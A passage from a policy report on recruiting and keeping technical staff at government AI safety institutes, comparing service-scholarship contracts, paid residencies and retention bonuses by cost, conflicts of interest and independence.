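The main objection is that the contract would hold only people who already wanted the job. An $80,000 debt means little to a graduate with a $1 million offer, and the students an institute most wants are the most likely to get one. The field also changes quickly, so a thesis on how to attack the models of 2026 may be of limited use by 2028, although the student will have learned how to design an experiment. CAISSI would also choose from a small pool, perhaps a few hundred citizens with relevant skills in each year's class.

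Students could have conflicts of interest before they join the institute, because some work in laboratories that receive money or computing power from AI companies, or write papers with company researchers. The institute would have to ask about these links when it selects students and keep those with links to a company from testing that company's models.

A reserved post depends on the institute's budget. If the institute shrinks, a student could lose the post after turning down other offers and spending two years on a topic that mainly interests the government. Jobs involving AI are also at risk. One research group at the Internal Revenue Service lost 63 employees in 2025 who had worked on AI at least part of the time, according to a Government Accountability Office report that MeriTalk describes. In October 2026, some federal workers who had lost their jobs in 2025 were still struggling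 to find work that matched their skills (Newhouse, 2026, *Some former federal employees are still struggling to find the right fit*). AI researchers should find work more easily than most, but they might still have to repay the award.

The institute should therefore set aside the first year's salary when the student signs, and cancel the debt if it cannot provide the job. It could also let the student serve at a national laboratory or university instead. CAISI has no regular annual appropriation, so it would struggle to convincingly promise a job in 2029. UK AISI has several years of committed funding and can hire foreign graduates, so this design suits Britain better.

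### Paid residencies

A residency is a salaried job for a year or two, with training and close supervision but no debt or buyout. The Epidemic Intelligence Service recruits outbreak investigators this way. In technology, the US Digital Corps offers short early-career appointments on a much smaller scale than the Tech Force, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. Robles (2026) reported in *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* that the Digital Corps graduated its largest class so far in July 2026.

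An institute can see how good residents are before it offers anyone a permanent post, and residents owe nothing if it has to shrink. At a salary of $85,000, each resident would cost about $110,000 a year with benefits. Supervision might take a fifth of a senior engineer's time, which adds $50,000. The total, about $160,000, is similar to the full cost of a scholar in the high case, before counting the time the institute would also have to spend supervising the scholar.

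Residents may leave just as they become useful, or before their security clearances are granted. CAISSI also has few senior staff to supervise them, and with 20 to 30 employees it might be able to take only four or five residents at a time.

A residency can also create a revolving door between an institute and the companies it tests. Tech Force draws managers from about 30 companies, and Nextgov/FCW's *Trump's Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026) reported that questions about managers' conflicts of interest remained open. Engineers can seek jobs with the partner companies after their two years, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *OPM Extends Tech Force Deadline as Program Tests New Federal Hiring Model*.

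This may be tolerable at an agency that builds websites. At an institute that tests AI models, a resident who hopes to join a particular company next year has a reason not to embarrass it now. Federal law bars employees from matters that affect a company they are negotiating with for a job, but it does not cover someone who hopes for an offer later. An institute could reduce the problem by using its own staff as managers and by offering permanent posts to the best residents well before they start looking elsewhere, but it would still lose some of them to AI companies.

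### Retention payments

Instead of training new people, an institute could pay its current staff to stay. It might offer a tester $40,000 to work for one more year, paid at the end of that year. If a company hired her after six months, it would have no buyout to pay, and the institute would not have lost any money.

A current employee already has a clearance and knows the institute's methods, so each additional year from her is worth more than a year from a new graduate. The institute also knows how good she is, which it cannot know about a student. If the institute closes her team, she can leave without a debt, although a fair contract would pay her for the months she had served.

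The cost of preventing each departure depends heavily on who receives the payments. Suppose an institute has 20 technical staff and five leave each year. Offering all 20 of them $40,000 costs up to $800,000. If the payments cut departures by a third, roughly the effect of Florida's one-time bonus for teachers, they prevent fewer than two departures, at up to about $480,000 each. If the institute instead offers $40,000 only to the eight people it would find hardest to replace, four of whom would otherwise leave, and two of those four stay, each prevented departure costs at most $160,000.

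That estimate may be too optimistic for people with offers from AI companies. For the experienced CAISSI engineer with a $305,000 pay gap, a $40,000 payment changes the decision only if she values the work at between $265,000 and $305,000. The federal cap on total pay leaves little room to offer more. The payments would have more effect on staff whose alternative is a university or an ordinary software company.

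Retention bonuses also depend on the institute having good people to keep, and CAISI has so few employees that it needs recruits as well. A bonus would not have kept the director whom the administration dismissed within days of hiring him.

Discretionary bonuses could also threaten the institute's independence. If a political appointee decides each year who receives $40,000, staff may hesitate to publish results the appointee dislikes. The institute should tie payments to skills and posts named in advance, and keep test results out of the decision. UK AISI's technical allowance avoids much of this risk because it is part of regular pay, so staff don't have to win it again each year.
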